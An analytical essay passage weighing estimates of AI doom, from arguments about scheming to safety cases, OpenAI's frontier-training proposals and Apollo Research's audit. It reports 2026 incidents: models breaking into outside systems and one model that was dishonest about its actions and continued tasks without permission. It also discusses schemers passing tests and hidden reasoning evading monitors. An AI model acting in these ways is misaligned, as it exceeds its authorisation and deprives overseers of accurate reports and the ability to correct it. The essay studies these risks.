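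One of several replies from readers was that the essay counts the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on the adjustable numbers inside it, and far more settings of those numbers produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Someone who counts settings would expect the network to learn addition, but might still expect it to learn a bad goal, because "be helpful in the way people really mean" is far from the simplest goal.

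Another reply was that schemers are a special case. Researchers can test a network on sums it hasn't seen, but a capable schemer would give good answers in every test whatever its goal, so good results would not be evidence about that goal. Critics also pointed out that networks generalise well partly because people spent years developing methods for it, and nobody has yet done comparable work on scheming.

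Given these replies, the addition example doesn't settle the question. As one sceptical reader objected, the number of possibilities matters little when some are more likely than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, it could have any of infinitely many biases, but we can still be confident that the true one is near 60%.

Researchers might study such weights with experiments like one mentioned in the same discussion, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels, the AI learned to look for it. So training can produce the wrong goal even when the results look perfect, and a small change can correct it, at least in a simple game where people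 know what to change.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less", which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Showing that the counting argument has no force only returns the probability to what it was without that argument. They give some further reasons, such as that networks tend to change their output gradually as the input changes, while a schemer would have to switch abruptly once it saw a chance to escape. But these reasons are brief and concern future systems that nobody has examined. The 0.1% also excludes catastrophes that don't involve scheming, including those that people cause on purpose.

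### The case beyond counting

Besides counting possibilities, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well, and nobody chooses or can read the goals that result. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks also tends to make it pursue its aims persistently. Those aims, they argue, will be only loosely related to what the trainers wanted, just as evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who use contraception.

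A superintelligence with such aims would then win any conflict. We can predict that a strong chess program will beat us even though we can't predict its moves. People would have to develop their safety methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods would have to work the first time on a system that could.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book relies on analogies and lacks a testable theory. The analogy with evolution is particularly open to question, because evolution had no intentions and could act on behaviour only through genes, over many generations. AI trainers can correct particular behaviour directly, examine the result and try again, as Langosco's team did with the coin. The chess comparison assumes that the AI already has the equivalent of a full set of pieces, which RAND's researchers doubted.

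The argument about a single attempt is harder to answer. It raises the problem of the untestable event again, since no number of successes with weak systems can show that a method will work on a much stronger one. That is a reason to doubt the method, but being nearly certain of failure also requires believing that the difference between weak and strong systems will defeat almost any method people could devise.

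The book's claim depends on every part of this case being true. If there are four parts, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. For that chance to reach 95%, each part would need a probability of nearly 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the parts are close to certain. I don't think the analogies are strong enough to support that, but they are strong enough to make a one-in-a-million estimate of doom look reckless.

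Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. If there is a 1% chance that this argument is flawed, and humanity would then have an even chance of surviving, the overall chance of survival is at least 0.5%, which is half a million times the 0.000001% he allows. He may also be right that nobody can ever *guarantee* control, but that wouldn't make failure nearly certain. Most airliners never crash, even though nobody can guarantee that a given one won't.

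### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these probabilities. In their 2024 essay, they consider three ways to justify such an estimate and argue that none works for AI catastrophe. Insurers can use past frequencies, but no earlier event resembles AI catastrophe closely enough. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a theory of how asteroids move, but there is no such theory for AI. The third way is to rely on people's judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense for a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

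Some people who work on AI safety share part of this concern. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as Turntrout, worried in a memo that activists and lobbyists in Washington were asking for policies based on unsound arguments, including the counting argument.

Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers replied that uncertainty counts against inaction as well as action. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that restricting AI could increase the risk, a claim that needs as much support as its opposite. Price's point that doing nothing is also a choice applies here. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above one in eight million. A government that turns it down must believe that the risk is lower than that, that the measure wouldn't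 work or would do harm, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

I think this reply is right, but the government only has to decide whether the risk is above or below one in eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore support a measure this cheap without accepting anyone's estimate. Their objection matters more for a long ban on AI development, which might be worthwhile if the risk is 20% but not if it is 0.1%.

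Another problem, raised by one reader, is that there is no well-defined chance of doom from AI if nobody does anything, as there is for an asteroid hitting the Earth. Companies already try to make their AI systems controllable in order to sell them, so a probability of doom includes a guess about what people will do. That guess may change when people read the probability.

### What can be tested

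Researchers can test some of the premises behind claims of near-certain safety and near-certain doom, such as whether AI systems follow their instructions and whether safety tests reveal how those systems will behave later, although nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Several events in 2026 were evidence against the premise that AI systems stay within their instructions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest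 about what it had done and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission.

A recent case also counts against the premise that testing will find dangerous behaviour before people start using a system. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI discovered the failures while its own staff were using the model. It paused access and later restored some of it, with new tests and closer monitoring.

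A case for safety can no longer depend on AI systems reliably doing only what people authorise. But we can't work out the chance of extinction from these incidents. Companies found the problems and stopped the systems, and some of the incidents happened in tests designed to encourage attacks. We can't even calculate how often such systems misbehave without knowing how many times people used similar ones.

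The incidents are also only weak evidence for doom, because many optimists expected AI systems to misbehave sometimes. Suppose people who expect doom gave such incidents a 95% chance by 2026, and people who don't gave them 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, a little less than one bit. Someone who put the risk of doom at 5% should then raise it to about 9%. The ratio would be larger for an optimist who had called such incidents nearly impossible.

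In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find tests that would settle more of the disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and they spent weeks discussing their reasons. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 200. Neither group expected evidence arriving by 2030 to close much of this gap. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their answers were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, which suggests that much of their dispute was about how soon things could go wrong.

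### Safety cases

Some engineers ask what a developer should have to show before going ahead, rather than trying to estimate the chance of doom. One answer is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. They date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

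A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not cause serious harm in this setting", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be matched with evidence. Even an unfinished case can be useful. *Safety Cases Explained* points out that trying to write one reveals gaps and shows researchers what to study next.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI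 plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

The proposal puts the practical burden on the developer, who has to stop if the documents aren't good enough. OpenAI has since made similar suggestions about other decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's view that nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported an OpenAI proposal that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI left open who would enforce this. It also published figures for its own models to help develop a common measure of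 capability, but outsiders can't verify those figures.

By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its normal process. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases and give it more confidence in going ahead. Mowshowitz had written in September that he didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

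The value of a safety case depends partly on who checks it. A company that writes and approves its own safety case has the conflict of interest that Eric Johnson described at CERN. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

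Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards, that demanding tests do not lead them to try, that they have not tried while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Unlike most claims about doom or safety, these are specific enough that a single clear counterexample would refute any of them.

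But these claims aren't independent. If a model could hide its reasoning, it might also behave well in the tests and leave no trace of an attempt during ordinary use. Suppose each of the last three claims has a 10% chance of being false without the assessors noticing. The chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if hidden reasoning would cause all three together. The first claim, which depends on examining the training itself, may therefore add more to the case than another round of tests would.

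A safety case of this kind could justify continuing a training run that people can monitor and stop, but it can't show that the chance of catastrophe is as low as one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate that low from experience would take about three million comparable uses without a serious failure. AI agents may well carry out that many tasks, but the count has to start again when the developer trains a more capable model, because that model may fail in new ways.
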